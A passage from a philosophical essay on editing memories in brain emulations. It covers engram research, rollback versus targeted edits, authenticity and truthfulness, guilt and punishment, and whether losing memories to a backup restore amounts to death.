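The same laboratory later changed how a memory felt. In *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014) gave male mice shocks in a box and labelled the neurons active at the time. They then put the mice in a chamber where entering one end turned on a light that reactivated those neurons, and the mice avoided that end. Next, the researchers reactivated the neurons for 12 minutes while each mouse spent time with two females. Two days later, the mice were drawn to the light instead. They were also less afraid of the original box, although they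 had not been back there since the shocks. Conversely, when the researchers shocked mice while reactivating a memory of time with a female, the mice came to avoid the light.

This did not work when the team labelled neurons in the amygdala, a region that helps produce fear and reward responses. Those neurons kept producing the old response, and mice with a labelled fear memory froze more when they returned to the first box. Redondo and colleagues conclude that individual amygdala cells are probably wired for either fear or reward, whereas hippocampal cells can change which amygdala cells they activate. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes similar evidence that the hippocampus encodes what something is, while other areas determine whether it is good or bad.

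This suggests that an editor would dampen a memory by weakening the links between the record of the event and the cells that produce fear, and would erase it by removing the record itself. The amygdala result also suggests that choosing the wrong cells could make the fear worse.

### Why access to the data is not enough

The neuroscientist David Glanzman told a symposium that finding one memory among the brain's 100 billion neurons, each with about 10,000 connections, would be an overwhelming challenge (*The Ethics of Altering Memory Get a Bit Ahead of the Science*, Scientific American). In an emulation, an engineer could reach any of those connections without surgery, but would still have to identify which ones hold the memory.

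One difficulty is that a memory extends across many parts of the brain. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* found that switching on a memory's cells in one region activated connected groups of cells elsewhere, so deleting one group might leave a fainter version of the memory. Neurons also keep joining and leaving an engram as the memory settles, according to the review *Mapping memory at scale*, so a list of the cells active during Ruth's assault would now be out of date.

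The same cells also serve other memories. *The Quest for the Hippocampal Memory Engram* describes experiments in which animals learned two things within a few hours and stored them in overlapping groups of neurons. Silencing the shared neurons stopped one memory from triggering the other but left each memory intact. This gives some hope that edits can be selective, though they might damage the links between memories. If Ruth had phoned her sister an hour before the assault and an editor removed the shared neurons, she might still remember the call but no longer connect it with the rest of that evening. Since changes at particular connections between neurons seem to keep overlapping memories distinct, an editor would probably do better to alter connections than to delete whole cells.

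A memory may also affect how its owner makes decisions. In *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*, Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues (2026) reactivated mice's memories of a particular setting while the mice performed a task. The mice applied the decision rule that belonged to that setting rather than making one fixed movement. An edit to Ruth's emulation might similarly change how it judges strangers, and nobody would detect this by asking only what it remembers.

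Even a failure to remember does not prove that a memory has gone. Drugs that block protein production can cause amnesia in animals, but *How Fear Memory is Updated* explains that researchers have restored the forgotten memories by activating cells they had labelled during learning. If an engineer edited Ruth's emulation and it could not recall the assault when asked, the edit might have hidden the memory rather than removed it.

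### A local edit and a rollback

Suppose an emulation of a man named Omar lives in a virtual city. An intruder breaks into the city and assaults the emulation for ten minutes. The next day, the emulation asks its operator to remove the memory, but the emulation's last snapshot is five months old.

Such a gap is plausible because snapshots could be large. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that a simulated mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, so an operator might not save a snapshot every day.

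To roll back the emulation, the operator would only have to restart it from the old snapshot, without knowing anything about how brains store memories. This would erase the memory of the assault, the fear it caused and every later thought about it, but also everything else since the snapshot, including the Portuguese that Omar's emulation has learned and a friendship it has made. If the emulation runs at normal human speed, it would lose about five months of its life, or roughly 22,000 minutes for every minute of the assault. A later section discusses whether such a loss amounts to killing someone.

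Saving the present state before the rollback would help only a little. The operator could return to the version that remembers the assault, but could not move its knowledge of Portuguese into the older version without understanding how the model stores that knowledge.

A local edit would take longer:

1. The operator saves the emulation's present state.
2. The emulation recalls the assault while the software records which neurons are active. It then recalls ordinary evenings in the same street, for comparison.
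3. The operator works out which connections the assault changed, and which of those also serve other memories.
4. The operator decides whether to weaken the fear or remove the record of the event, and calculates new values for the connections.
5. The operator makes the change on a copy and tests the result.
6. If the test succeeds, the operator makes the same change to the original.

Nobody knows how to do the third and fourth steps. Comparing the emulation with its old snapshot would not be enough, because it would show every connection that had changed in five months, including those changed by the Portuguese lessons. Snapshots from just before and just after the assault would greatly narrow the search. Regular saving therefore makes local edits easier and also means that a rollback erases less.

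Even a precise edit could leave behind other memories that refer to the erased one. If Omar's emulation had told its friend about the assault that morning, it would remember discussing an event that it could no longer recall. The operator would have to leave this gap or erase the memory of the conversation too, and each further erasure would risk damaging other memories.

An operator may be able to recover some of what a rollback destroys. If the operator had recorded everything the emulation saw and heard, and the software always responded to the same inputs in the same way, the operator could restart the old snapshot and replay the recording of those five months, stopping just before the assault. Only the final day would be missing. But if the emulation were conscious, it would have to live through the five months again, including whatever was painful in them.

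Without such a recording, rollback is a very poor way to treat Omar's emulation. Therapy or a simulated drug might reduce its fear without erasing anything else. Rollback would be a better option if the operator had saved a snapshot an hour before the assault.

### Saving, testing and undoing

Some of the strongest safety objections to editing human memories concern permanent damage. Guevara and Muñoz worry that the permanent genetic changes required for optogenetics could compromise the brain's circuits. González-Márquez (2023), in *Neuromodulation and memory*, warns that changing one memory could alter others associated with it and unintentionally change a person's feelings and behaviour.

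The objection about genes does not apply to an emulation, since an engineer can change a simulated neuron directly. The objection about side effects still applies but is weaker, because the engineer can restore a snapshot.

However, restoring the snapshot erases everything the emulation has experienced since the edit, which could be an hour or ten years of its life. The engineer could instead keep a list of the altered connections and change only those back. But the emulation would have gone on learning with the new values, and the old ones might no longer fit. After a few years, even an edit that was easy to reverse at first may be practically permanent.

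Testing an edit on a copy should catch some mistakes before they affect the original. A one-week test would reveal that the edit had damaged the emulation's speech, but it might miss a change in the emulation's commitments, which could take months to appear. González-Márquez imagines a man whose childhood trauma led him to found a charity for abuse victims. After doctors erase his memory of the trauma, he loses his commitment to the charity and thinks about taking better-paid work.

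A copy used to test an edit is another subject who can be harmed, and longer tests add to the moral concern. A failed edit could leave the copy of Omar's emulation confused or in pain. After the test, the engineer would have to delete the copy, store it or let it continue living. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe an extreme version of this problem, in which a company builds an emulation called Emma by trial and error, and she passes through states resembling dreams or psychosis before she can think coherently. They argue that developing such a mind could easily involve deep wrongs, including suffering and wrongful destruction.

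Testing one edit is far less drastic, but it still transfers risk from the original to the copy. It also raises the question of whether the copy can consent. The engineer could reduce the harm by stopping the test at the first sign of distress, or by starting with a simulated piece of brain too small to have experiences. Starting small would work only if someone could tell which pieces are too small.

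### Memory and the body

The body's part in memory gives Guevara and Muñoz a further reason to worry about precise edits. They argue as follows:

1. The body helps people form, keep and recall memories.
2. Neurotechnology changes memories by acting on the nervous system alone.
3. So a precise change to a memory could leave the brain and body out of step.

They support the first premise with research showing, for example, that gestures help people learn words and that breathing affects how people remember smells. They also cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who thinks emotional experiences leave *somatic markers*, bodily reactions that later steer people away from some choices and toward others. The psychiatrist Bessel van der Kolk goes further, holding that the body stores trauma in posture and muscle tension. On this view, Ruth's shoulders might still tighten when she hears footsteps,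 even after the memory is erased.

Most of this evidence shows that the body influences memory, not that the body stores it. Guevara and Muñoz themselves describe somatic markers as stored patterns of neural activity. Ruth's habit of tensing her shoulders could likewise depend on circuits in her brain. If so, a faithful brain emulation would contain the habit, but would still need a body to produce the reaction and feel it.

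An emulation with a detailed virtual body would therefore face the same risk as Ruth. After an edit, the engineer would have to check its posture, breathing and pulse as well as what it could recall. A rollback would have to restore both the body and the brain. Otherwise, Omar's emulation could wake up without the memory but with its simulated stress hormones still high.

Giving an emulation a crude simulated body, or no body at all, could change how frightening a memory feels. An engineer could therefore change how an emulation experiences its memories without editing the stored memories. Switching off the simulated adrenal glands might make an assault less frightening to remember, but it could also take some of the excitement out of remembering a wedding. This decision needs the same moral justification as any other memory modification, even if the engineer thinks of it as a way to save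 computing power.

### How far brain emulation has come

No human emulation exists, and current models of animal brains lack much of what someone would need to edit a memory. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulations, which reproduce a brain's internal causes, from simulations, which may only reproduce its outputs. A language model trained on Ruth's diary might write as she does, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

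Brain emulation has progressed furthest in small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, reproduce some basic behaviour in a simulated body. Researchers have mapped all the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, and models based on such maps correctly predict how some circuits control feeding and grooming. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons controlling a virtual body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a post on an investment website, says the virtual fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections in response to experience.

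Work on mammals is much further from emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of individual connections is about one cubic millimetre. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Much larger simulations exist, but they do not copy anyone's brain. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes a German team that showed it could run a network with as many neurons and connections as the human cerebral cortex. The mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny commented that a simulation can match the brain's size without simulating the brain.

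Forecasts vary widely. The median respondent in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues expected the first emulation of a roundworm around 2045, of a mouse around 2065 and of a human around 2125. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay from Asimov Press, describes a human emulation as likely within the next few decades. It notes that a 2023 report estimated that mapping the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, but that new methods might do it in about five years for $100 million.

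Some of those methods appeared after the 2024 survey, so its respondents may have been too pessimistic about mapping. But a better map of Ruth's connections would not show how they change with experience. Without that knowledge, her emulation might remember the assault but be unable to remember asking for help.

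## Truthfulness, authenticity and guilt

Suppose an engineer erases the assault from the memory of Ruth's emulation. The emulation now sleeps through the night, and tests find no other damage. But it falsely believes that the walk home three years ago was uneventful. Some philosophers think this false belief is a real loss, even if the emulation never notices it and is happier as a result.

The US President's Council on Bioethics gave the best-known statement of this worry in its report *Beyond Therapy* (2003). The Council accepted that drugs might ease real suffering by rewriting memories, but feared that they would do so by "falsifying our perception of the world and undermining our true identity". It also feared that they would make shameful acts seem less shameful than they are. One of its examples was Shakespeare's Lady Macbeth, who helps her husband murder King Duncan and later cannot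 stop trying to wash the blood from her hands. A drug that cleared her memory would end her torment, but it seems wrong for her to take it.

Erler (2011), in *Does memory modification threaten our authenticity?*, rejects the Council's claim about identity. If "identity" means being the same individual over time, Lady Macbeth would still exist after forgetting a murder. If it means the story she tells about her life, forgetting would change that story, but this isn't wrong in itself. A corrupt man who reforms also changes his story, and deserves praise for it. Erler keeps the concern about falsehood but makes it more exact, arguing that editing memories can make a life inauthentic by making it less truthful, and also by stopping people from responding to past events as they have reason to.

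### False beliefs and missing responses

If Lady Macbeth erased her memory of the murder, she would believe she had no part in it. Erler's other example of a false life is Carl, a killer who was abused as a child. Carl erases his memories of both the abuse and his crimes, and then believes he had an untroubled childhood and has never done anyone much harm. Erler would allow him to erase the memories of abuse if they caused great suffering that neither therapy nor propranolol could relieve. But he thinks Carl plausibly owes it to the man he shot to remember shooting him.

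Erler (2022), in *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, explains why truthfulness might matter. People who know their own past can learn from their mistakes and give others an accurate idea of who they are. His example is John, who has had a series of sexual encounters, some of them unprotected, and erases the memories to help himself settle down. John doesn't mean to deceive his next partner, but he may infect them. Many people also value truth for its own sake. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that would give its user a convincing illusion of a wonderful life, and many who consider the example conclude that a less happy life in contact with reality could be better. The argument against erasure is then:

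1. It is good to live with reasonably accurate beliefs about one's own past.
2. Erasing a reasonably accurate memory of an important event makes those beliefs less accurate.
3. So there is a reason not to erase such a memory, though a stronger reason can outweigh it.

Severe suffering could be a stronger reason to erase a memory. Erler goes further and argues that erasing a memory can be permissible even when keeping it would be better. He borrows from Glannon the case of a young scientist who makes a serious error in a conference talk and cannot answer his critics. If the scientist kept the memory, he might work harder and do important research, for which he would deserve praise. But he would not act wrongly if he erased it, just this once, and had a calmer, less impressive career. On this view, the objection more often makes erasing a memory inadvisable than wrong. As a compromise, Erler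 also suggests erasing the episodic memory of an event but keeping the knowledge that it happened.

If Lady Macbeth only dampens her memory, she can describe the murder accurately but no longer feels guilty. She believes nothing false about what happened, so the argument above doesn't apply to her. Erler still considers her inauthentic, because she had good reason to feel guilt and would have felt it if she hadn't taken a drug to avoid it. An assassin who had never felt guilt would be callous but not inauthentic.

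*Memory-Modulation* (Lavazza, 2018) retells Erler's hardest case, in which the person who takes the drug has done nothing wrong. Classmates bullied Elisabeth and Sonya at school and now invite them both to parties. Sonya goes happily, but Elisabeth wants an apology first. Elisabeth envies Sonya's ease, so she takes propranolol and can then treat her old classmates as if she had forgiven them. Erler assumes that both women's original reactions were reasonable, but he still thinks Elisabeth has abandoned part of herself, because refusing to forgive was her own response to the bullying.

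Lavazza objects that forgiving is not the same as forgetting, since someone who forgives thinks about the wrong and consciously overcomes it. That seems right, and it may explain some of the unease about Elisabeth, who gets the comfort of having forgiven people without deciding to forgive them. But if Sonya's ease is as reasonable as Elisabeth's resentment, Elisabeth has only a weak reason to keep her resentment when it spoils her life.

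Erler's argument has even less force against dampening Ruth's fear. She has reason to be angry with the man who attacked her, but the attack gives her no reason to have nightmares. A treatment that stopped the nightmares but left the anger would still let her respond as she has reason to.

### What it means to be true to oneself

Erler's verdict on Elisabeth assumes that she has a *true self*, made up of the traits she has before the edit, not those she would like to have. Lavazza connects such views with the idea of a "rigid identity", a stable core that people can discover in themselves and ought to preserve. Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, points out that a duty to preserve one's traits would require a thoroughly bad person to stay bad. Erler avoids this result by objecting only where staying true to oneself would be valuable. But the objection to Elisabeth's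 choice then depends more on whether her resentment is worth keeping than on whether it is hers.

The philosopher David DeGrazia holds that people create themselves. As Erler presents this view, a person's attempt to change herself is authentic if it is honest and autonomous. It is autonomous if she wants to make the change, identifies with that wish, and did not come to identify with it mainly through influences that she would reject on reflection. Elisabeth meets both conditions. Lady Macbeth would not be honest if she erased her memory of the murder, because she would be deceiving herself about what she had done. It is less clear whether she would be dishonest if she only dampened the memory. A defender of DeGrazia could say that she would be deceiving herself about how wrong the murder was, but that assumes there are moral facts for her to be wrong about.

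Leuenberger combines discovery and creation in a narrative account. A person is authentic if she lives by a story of her life that is *sustainable* and *well-defined*. A sustainable story fits her experience well enough that she needn't keep ignoring evidence or explaining it away. A well-defined one leaves little doubt about what kind of person she is, because she has acted on it. A man who thinks of himself as a great novelist but never writes does not have a well-defined story. Leuenberger also cares about how a change comes about, even when the trait it affects is hardly central to who you are. If a hypnotist made you dislike apples, the dislike would be inauthentic.

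On this account, erasure is most worrying when the memory explains a lot about someone's later life. If Elisabeth had founded a campaign against bullying and then erased her memories of the bullying, she would no longer know one of her reasons for caring about the campaign. Erasing them just after she left school would have disrupted less, because fewer of her choices would have depended on them. Dampening a memory usually leaves the person's life story intact, and it can help someone whose trauma leaves her too exhausted to act as the person she takes herself to be. By this standard, treatment might make Ruth more authentic.

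Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, doubts that anyone can settle her identity alone. He adopts the bioethicist Françoise Baylis's view that people form their identities together. Someone presents a story about herself, others accept or dispute it, and she defends or revises it until her view of herself and theirs reach an "equilibrium", which lasts only until something disturbs it. The story doesn't have to be true. Zawadzki thinks requiring truth would deny too many people an identity, because many people deceive themselves and people readily invent explanations for gaps in their memory. He also suspects that not every culture shares the ideal of a truthful life. For him, the moral question is whether a person shapes her own story or has to live by one that others impose on her.

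He illustrates this with a fictional case inspired by Tarana Burke, who started the #MeToo movement. An activist whose work grew out of childhood abuse develops PTSD and considers erasing the memories. Other people could later tell her what had happened, but not everything it was like, and she might not feel that it had happened to her. Like González-Márquez's imagined charity founder, she might lose her commitment to the cause and take better-paid work. On Baylis's view, that change is not wrong in itself, and treatment could increase the woman's autonomy by freeing her from the effects of the trauma. It would be wrong if other people pressed her into the new life.

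Many people deceive themselves, which shows that someone can have an identity without an accurate story of their life, but not that accuracy is worthless. Zawadzki adds that an edit involves people other than the patient. If Ruth erased her memory of the assault, her sister would have to decide whether to go along with a version of Ruth's life that she knew was wrong.

Erler, DeGrazia and Leuenberger would all find something wrong with erasing an important truth about oneself. They disagree mainly about dampening. Calling it inauthentic requires the further claim that people should preserve their own ways of reacting, which is plausible for Lady Macbeth's guilt but much less so for Elisabeth's resentment.

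### Memory is already reconstructed

One reply to the Council is that it treats memory as a faithful record that drugs would corrupt. Hui and Fisher (2015), in *The ethics of molecular memory modification*, argue that the brain revises memories even when nobody interferes. The Council had heard much the same at its *Session 4* (2003), seven months before it published its report. A speaker said that recalling an event naturally blunts the memory of it, and that scientists who describe a paper from memory after five years always get it wrong.

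If memories are inaccurate enough, erasing one might not make a life any less truthful. Erler discusses a claim by Marijn Kroes and Rain Liivoja that people remember only about 30% of distressing events accurately, even when they feel sure. One study they cite, by Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch, asked people how they had heard about the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, first soon after it happened and again two and a half years later. The later accounts scored an average of 2.95 out of 7 for accuracy, or about 42%. But Erler also cites a study of memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found about 70% accuracy after three years. Accuracy also varied widely between people, with some of Neisser and Harsch's participants almost completely wrong and others largely right.

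Even the lower figures don't mean that most memories are false, because a score of 42% measures how much of an experience someone recalls correctly. Erler argues that people remember the gist of an event better than its details. Ruth may be wrong about the colour of the man's jacket or whom she phoned first, but not about whether he attacked her. Her reasons to be angry and to want him arrested depend on the gist, which erasure would remove. Ordinary errors also don't excuse deliberate falsehood, just as a newspaper editor's frequent mistakes don't entitle her to print a story that she knows is untrue.

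The reply therefore works only against a demand for perfect recall, which Erler and Leuenberger don't make. But it reverses the objection in some cases, because correcting or erasing a badly distorted memory could make a life more truthful. Erler suggests that people who want to erase a memory, especially one that isn't traumatic, should first check it against other evidence. Someone who learned that an embarrassing scene probably didn't happen as she remembers it might be relieved enough to keep the memory.

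### Guilt, remorse and punishment

Leuenberger explains that Lady Macbeth has more to lose by forgetting the murder than Ruth has by forgetting her assault, because people's actions reveal more about them than what happens to them does. The murder shows what Lady Macbeth values and is capable of, whereas the assault shows what Ruth's attacker is capable of. Ruth's response may also define her, so the difference is one of degree. Whether victims should keep their memories so that they can testify is a separate question.

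A wrongdoer can feel remorse without remembering the act. Suppose a driver hits a child, and a head injury from the crash erases her memory of the day. When the police show her the footage, she may feel terrible remorse because she believes she did it. An edit that left Lady Macbeth with semantic knowledge of the murder would therefore leave remorse possible.

Knowing the facts of a crime may not be enough to move someone to make amends. Leuenberger describes a patient known as R.B., who after an accident could picture scenes from his past and knew that they were his, but did not feel that they were. He felt no loss when he had to learn to walk again, because it seemed to him that someone else had once been able to walk. A murderer who remembered her crime in this way might accept every fact about it and still feel as if another person had committed it. This is speculation from a single patient.

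Erasing the knowledge as well would remove remorse altogether. Lady Macbeth could not confess to or apologise for something she didn't believe she had done.

Whether erasure lets her evade punishment depends on what punishment is for. Erasure would not stop a court from imprisoning her. But if the aim is to make offenders face what they did, she would escape part of the punishment, since she would have to take the court's word for her crime. And if her torment is part of what she deserves, erasure would spare her that. Whether a rollback could end an emulation's liability is a harder question, because it raises the question of who survives.

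Yang replies that keeping an offender in pain often produces no moral response. Some offenders regret the wrong they did, while others regret only that their sentence is so harsh. Lady Macbeth, for example, feels guilty but breaks down instead of making amends. Yang also denies that the pain of remorse can justify punishment by itself, particularly when it does more harm than good. He cites evidence that prisoners with untreated PTSD are more likely to reoffend than prisoners without it.

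Liao and Sandberg suggest that forgetting a crime might even help prevent another, because people may find it easier to do something again if they remember having done it before. Erler sets this proposal aside because there is little evidence that it would work better than methods that leave memories intact, and because somebody might have to make sure that the offender never came across evidence of the crime.

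Yang's reply supports treating an offender's torment but gives little support for erasing the memory of the crime. If Lady Macbeth is too distressed to do anything but wash her hands, dampening the memory a little might enable her to confess, but erasing it would not. The evidence about prisoners supports treating PTSD, which doctors can do without removing anyone's knowledge of what they did. Treatment should leave some guilt, because Lady Macbeth has reason to feel it and it may move her to act.

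### The same arguments applied to an emulation

None of these arguments depends on biology. If it is good for Ruth to have accurate beliefs about her past, it is also good for her emulation to have them. The emulation began to run after the assault, so whether it was itself assaulted depends on whether it is the same person as Ruth. Either way, the memory is accurate about what happened in the street and explains why the emulation is afraid of footsteps, so erasing the memory would still remove an important truth.

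The reply that people already reconstruct their memories is weaker for emulations. A faithful emulation would revise its memories as people do, but an operator could record everything it saw and heard and check any memory against the recording. If Omar's emulation remembered three attackers and the recording showed one, the operator could correct the number instead of erasing the whole memory. There would be no such recording of events before the scan. A snapshot of Ruth's emulation would show only how she remembered the assault on the day the laboratory scanned her.

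A recording or a sealed snapshot could also preserve the truth after an edit. Yang makes a similar point about electronic records, which can serve people as "extended memory". Such a record might satisfy a court, but it would not by itself make the emulation's life truthful, because that depends on what the emulation believes. The record is useful to the emulation only if it knows the record exists. If it can also open the record, it can learn the truth whenever it chooses.

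Erler expects complete erasure to be difficult for humans to maintain. A woman who knows she has erased something will probably become curious about it. Her friends may mention the event, and photographs of it may survive. Forcing everyone else to keep quiet would restrict their freedom unacceptably. Erler therefore expects most people to end up with at least some semantic knowledge of what they erased, which limits the threat to truthfulness.

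That reassurance doesn't extend to an emulation in a virtual city. Its operator may control the photographs, the calendar and even the neighbours' memories, so a careful edit could leave the emulation no evidence against its false story. The story might then be sustainable in practice. Leuenberger holds that deliberately giving oneself false memories conflicts with authenticity even if no evidence would ever challenge them. Such a complete lack of contrary evidence would be unusual in human life, but an operator could make it routine.

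### An emulation that knows about the edit and one that does not

Suppose Omar's emulation asks its operator to erase its memory of the assault. The operator saves a snapshot, starts two emulations from it, and removes the memories of the assault and the request from both. The operator tells one emulation that it asked to forget a violent event, and that it may open a sealed record of what happened. The operator doesn't tell the other about the edit.

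The informed emulation has a gap in its memory but no false belief about that evening. If it feels uneasy in the street, it can guess why. Leuenberger likewise says that people can make better sense of a gap if they know they used a memory technique, even though knowing this doesn't fill the gap. The informed emulation can also ask for the memory back, or report that the edit seems to have gone wrong.

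The uninformed emulation believes it had an ordinary evening. If it feels uneasy in the street, it may conclude that it is becoming ill. It may also sincerely assure a new neighbour that the street is safe, and so mislead them. If it asks the operator about that evening, the operator must lie or reveal the secret.

An emulation that is told about an edit may imagine something worse than what happened, or open the record and become distressed again, though Erler thinks it plausible that knowing the general facts usually hurts less than reliving the event. If the emulation had suffered severely and even a hint would revive that suffering, secrecy might be the lesser evil. But the operator would then have to deceive it for as long as it ran, and Erler finds permanent deception by doctors ethically questionable even when the patient has agreed to it in advance. The better default is to tell the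 emulation that an edit took place and roughly what period it covers, and let it decide how much more to learn.

Telling an emulation the truth about what it has forgotten does not restore a missing response, and this matters most for wrongdoers. Suppose the intruder who attacked Omar's emulation is also an emulation, and its operator has erased its memory of the attack. The operator then tells the intruder what it did and plays it the recording. The intruder has accurate beliefs again and can apologise. But it may watch the recording as if it showed a stranger, and it cannot explain to its victim why it attacked, because the recording contains only sights and sounds, not the intruder's motives.

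A snapshot from before the edit would contain those motives. The operator could start a copy from it, and the copy might feel remorse and answer the victim's questions, but the edited emulation would feel no guiltier than before.

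## When losing memories amounts to dying

Suppose Omar's operator gives up on a local edit and restarts his emulation from the five-month-old snapshot. The emulation that wakes up remembers Omar's childhood but speaks no Portuguese and doesn't recognise its new friend. One could say that Omar's emulation has forgotten five months, or that it has died and an earlier version has taken its place. To choose between these descriptions, we need an account of what it takes to survive.

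### What it takes to survive

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) points out that "the same" can mean either exactly alike or one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. Painting one of them red changes how it looks, but it is still the same ball. When a friend says that Ruth is "not the same person" since the assault, they mean that Ruth herself has changed. To ask whether Ruth will survive is to ask whether anyone in the future will be Ruth, however much she changes.

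As Erler argued against the Council, people can survive a change in the story they tell about themselves. An exact copy of Ruth might also tell her story and be certain that it was Ruth, yet be wrong. So asking Omar's restored emulation who it thinks it is doesn't show whether the earlier one survived.

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke based survival on memory, claiming that nobody can have committed a crime unless he now remembers committing it. Parfit objects that this would make it impossible to forget anything one has done, yet he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. Parfit repairs the view with a chain of memories. A person doesn't have to remember a particular day twenty years ago, as long as she remembers some of yesterday, yesterday remembered some of the day before, and so on back to that day. He also counts other links, such as carrying out an earlier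 intention or keeping a belief, desire or trait.

Parfit calls direct links of this kind *psychological connectedness*. Ruth has thousands of these links to herself yesterday and far fewer to herself twenty years ago. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, in which each day preserves at least half as many links as a day does in nearly every actual life. On the *psychological criterion*, a later person is Ruth if that person is psychologically continuous with her, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched. The criterion excludes branching because two copies of Ruth could not both be Ruth unless they were the same person as each other.

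Animalists reject all of this, holding that each of us is a human organism, which survives as long as its life processes continue, whatever happens to its memories. Organisms can survive enormous changes, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly. Parfit discusses a closely related view, the *physical criterion*, on which a person survives if enough of her brain continues to exist as the brain of a living person.

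These views disagree about amnesia. If Ruth forgot the assault, Locke's original view would imply that she was not the woman the man attacked. The psychological criterion would imply that she was, because nearly everything else about her mind would carry over. Even people with severe amnesia usually remember how to speak and swim. Parfit allows that someone might survive losing every memory if enough of her character remained. Animalists think no amount of amnesia is fatal in itself.

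An emulation is not an organism, so animalism implies that Ruth's emulation is not Ruth, but it doesn't explain when the emulation would survive. The closest equivalent for emulations would tie survival to hardware, so moving an emulation to another computer would kill it. Bostrom and Shulman think instead that a transfer between computers can give a mind what it has reason to want from survival, and they compare a person who resumes life as an emulation to a patient who wakes from a coma. The psychological criterion could support them if a computer counts as the right kind of cause. But Ruth is still alive, so even on that criterion her emulation is someone else.

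*Personal identity and division* (Speaks 2018), a teaching handout on Parfit, illustrates a strange consequence of the rule against branching. After an accident, surgeons can save you only by transplanting the halves of your brain into new bodies. Each transplant has a 60% chance of success, so if the surgeons try only one, you have a 60% chance of surviving. If they try both, your chance falls to 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because under the rule you survive only if exactly one succeeds. If both succeed, neither resulting person is you. So if being the same individual is what matters, you should refuse the second transplant, even though it raises the chance that somebody wakes up with your mind from 60% to 84%.

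Most people would surely want both transplants. Parfit concludes that psychological connectedness and continuity are what we have reason to care about, and that identity matters much less than we suppose. An emulation would face the same choice if its operator had to restore it from a damaged file and could make two attempts on separate computers.

### Shriya's missing months

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines two conscious AI neighbours, Shriya and Alaleh, who have ordinary human emotions and pay for a backup once a year. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident. A week later a new robotic body arrives, running her backup from five months earlier. To this second Shriya, it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. Alaleh tells her what she has missed, and she has to retake her knitting course.

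Schwitzgebel compares this to a video game in which the player loses some progress and returns to a save point. But he also thinks there is something to mourn, since five months is a substantial part of a life. He then considers older backups. If Shriya could not afford one for ten years, a 25-year-old replaces a 35-year-old. If her last backup dates from when she was five, a child replaces her and will probably grow into a very different adult. That looks much more like death, so he suggests death may be a matter of degree.

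Sandberg similarly told Live Science that death is bad because it may involve suffering and always stops experience and identity irreversibly. An emulation restored from a backup after being destroyed loses only the time since that backup. He calls such losses "partial deaths" that seem less bad.

Sandberg's remark is about how bad a loss is, and it could be true even if every restoration were clearly survival or clearly death. Schwitzgebel also doubts that there is always a yes-or-no answer to whether the person survives. Parfit (1973) observes in *Later selves and moral principles* that most of us seem to assume the opposite, that any future person must be either us or someone else.

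Parfit argues against this assumption with a series of imaginary operations. In each one, surgeons replace slightly more of his cells than in the one before with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo. The first operation leaves him unharmed, and by the last nothing of him is left. Neighbouring operations differ by only a few cells, so it is hard to believe that one would leave him alive and the next would kill him. Shriya's backups form a similar series. If each were a minute older than the last, no single minute would make the difference between saving her life by restoring her and failing to save it.

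Someone who believes in souls could reply that there is always an answer, even if nobody can find it. Parfit thinks we have no evidence for souls or anything like them. If they don't exist, a person's survival may be like that of a club that stops meeting and starts again years later with some of the same members. Somebody who knew all about the meetings, the members and the rules could still ask whether it was really the same club, but they would be asking how to describe it, because there would be no further fact to discover. Parfit (1971), in *Personal identity*, says that identity is all-or-nothing in its logic but a matter of degree in its nature.

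A better measure of degree than elapsed time would be how much of what Shriya knew, wanted and cared about is lost. A child changes more in ten years than most adults do, and five months in which Shriya fell in love might matter more to her than five dull years.

Schwitzgebel also asks whom firefighters should rescue if they can save either two ordinary humans or Shriya and Alaleh, who have seven-month-old backups. He thinks they should probably save the humans. This could follow from a principle that applies to everyone, namely to save those who would lose most. As the backups get older, the case for putting the humans first weakens. But he warns that if irreplaceable humans always come first, in health care as well as in fires, AI persons will not have fully equal rights.

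Killing someone who has a backup differs from choosing whom to rescue. A murderer who doesn't know about Shriya's backup intends to end her life completely, and even a recent backup doesn't make his intention any better. A murderer who does know about it still destroys part of her life without asking her. Schwitzgebel adds that someone who secretly deletes her backup wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup.

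### Whether perfect erasure and rollback are equally fatal

Removing bad memories sounds like treatment, whereas wiping a mind and starting an old version sounds like killing. The following argument suggests that the two can amount to the same thing:

1. A perfect erasure of the last five months and a five-month rollback leave an emulation in exactly the same state.
2. Whether an emulation survives a change depends only on the relation between its earlier and later states.
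3. So either both procedures are fatal or neither is.

The two procedures end in the same state only if the erasure is extremely thorough. If an engineer removed every episodic memory that Omar's emulation had formed in the five months, it would still speak Portuguese and keep any values it had formed. It might also still warm to its friend without knowing why. To match a rollback, the engineer would have to remove all of this as well, and undo any changes to its older memories. Human amnesia is also less thorough than a rollback. A woman who lost five months to a head injury might still be able to knit, but Shriya has to take the course again. So the argument gives no reason to regard ordinary erasure as fatal, even if a rollback of the same length is.

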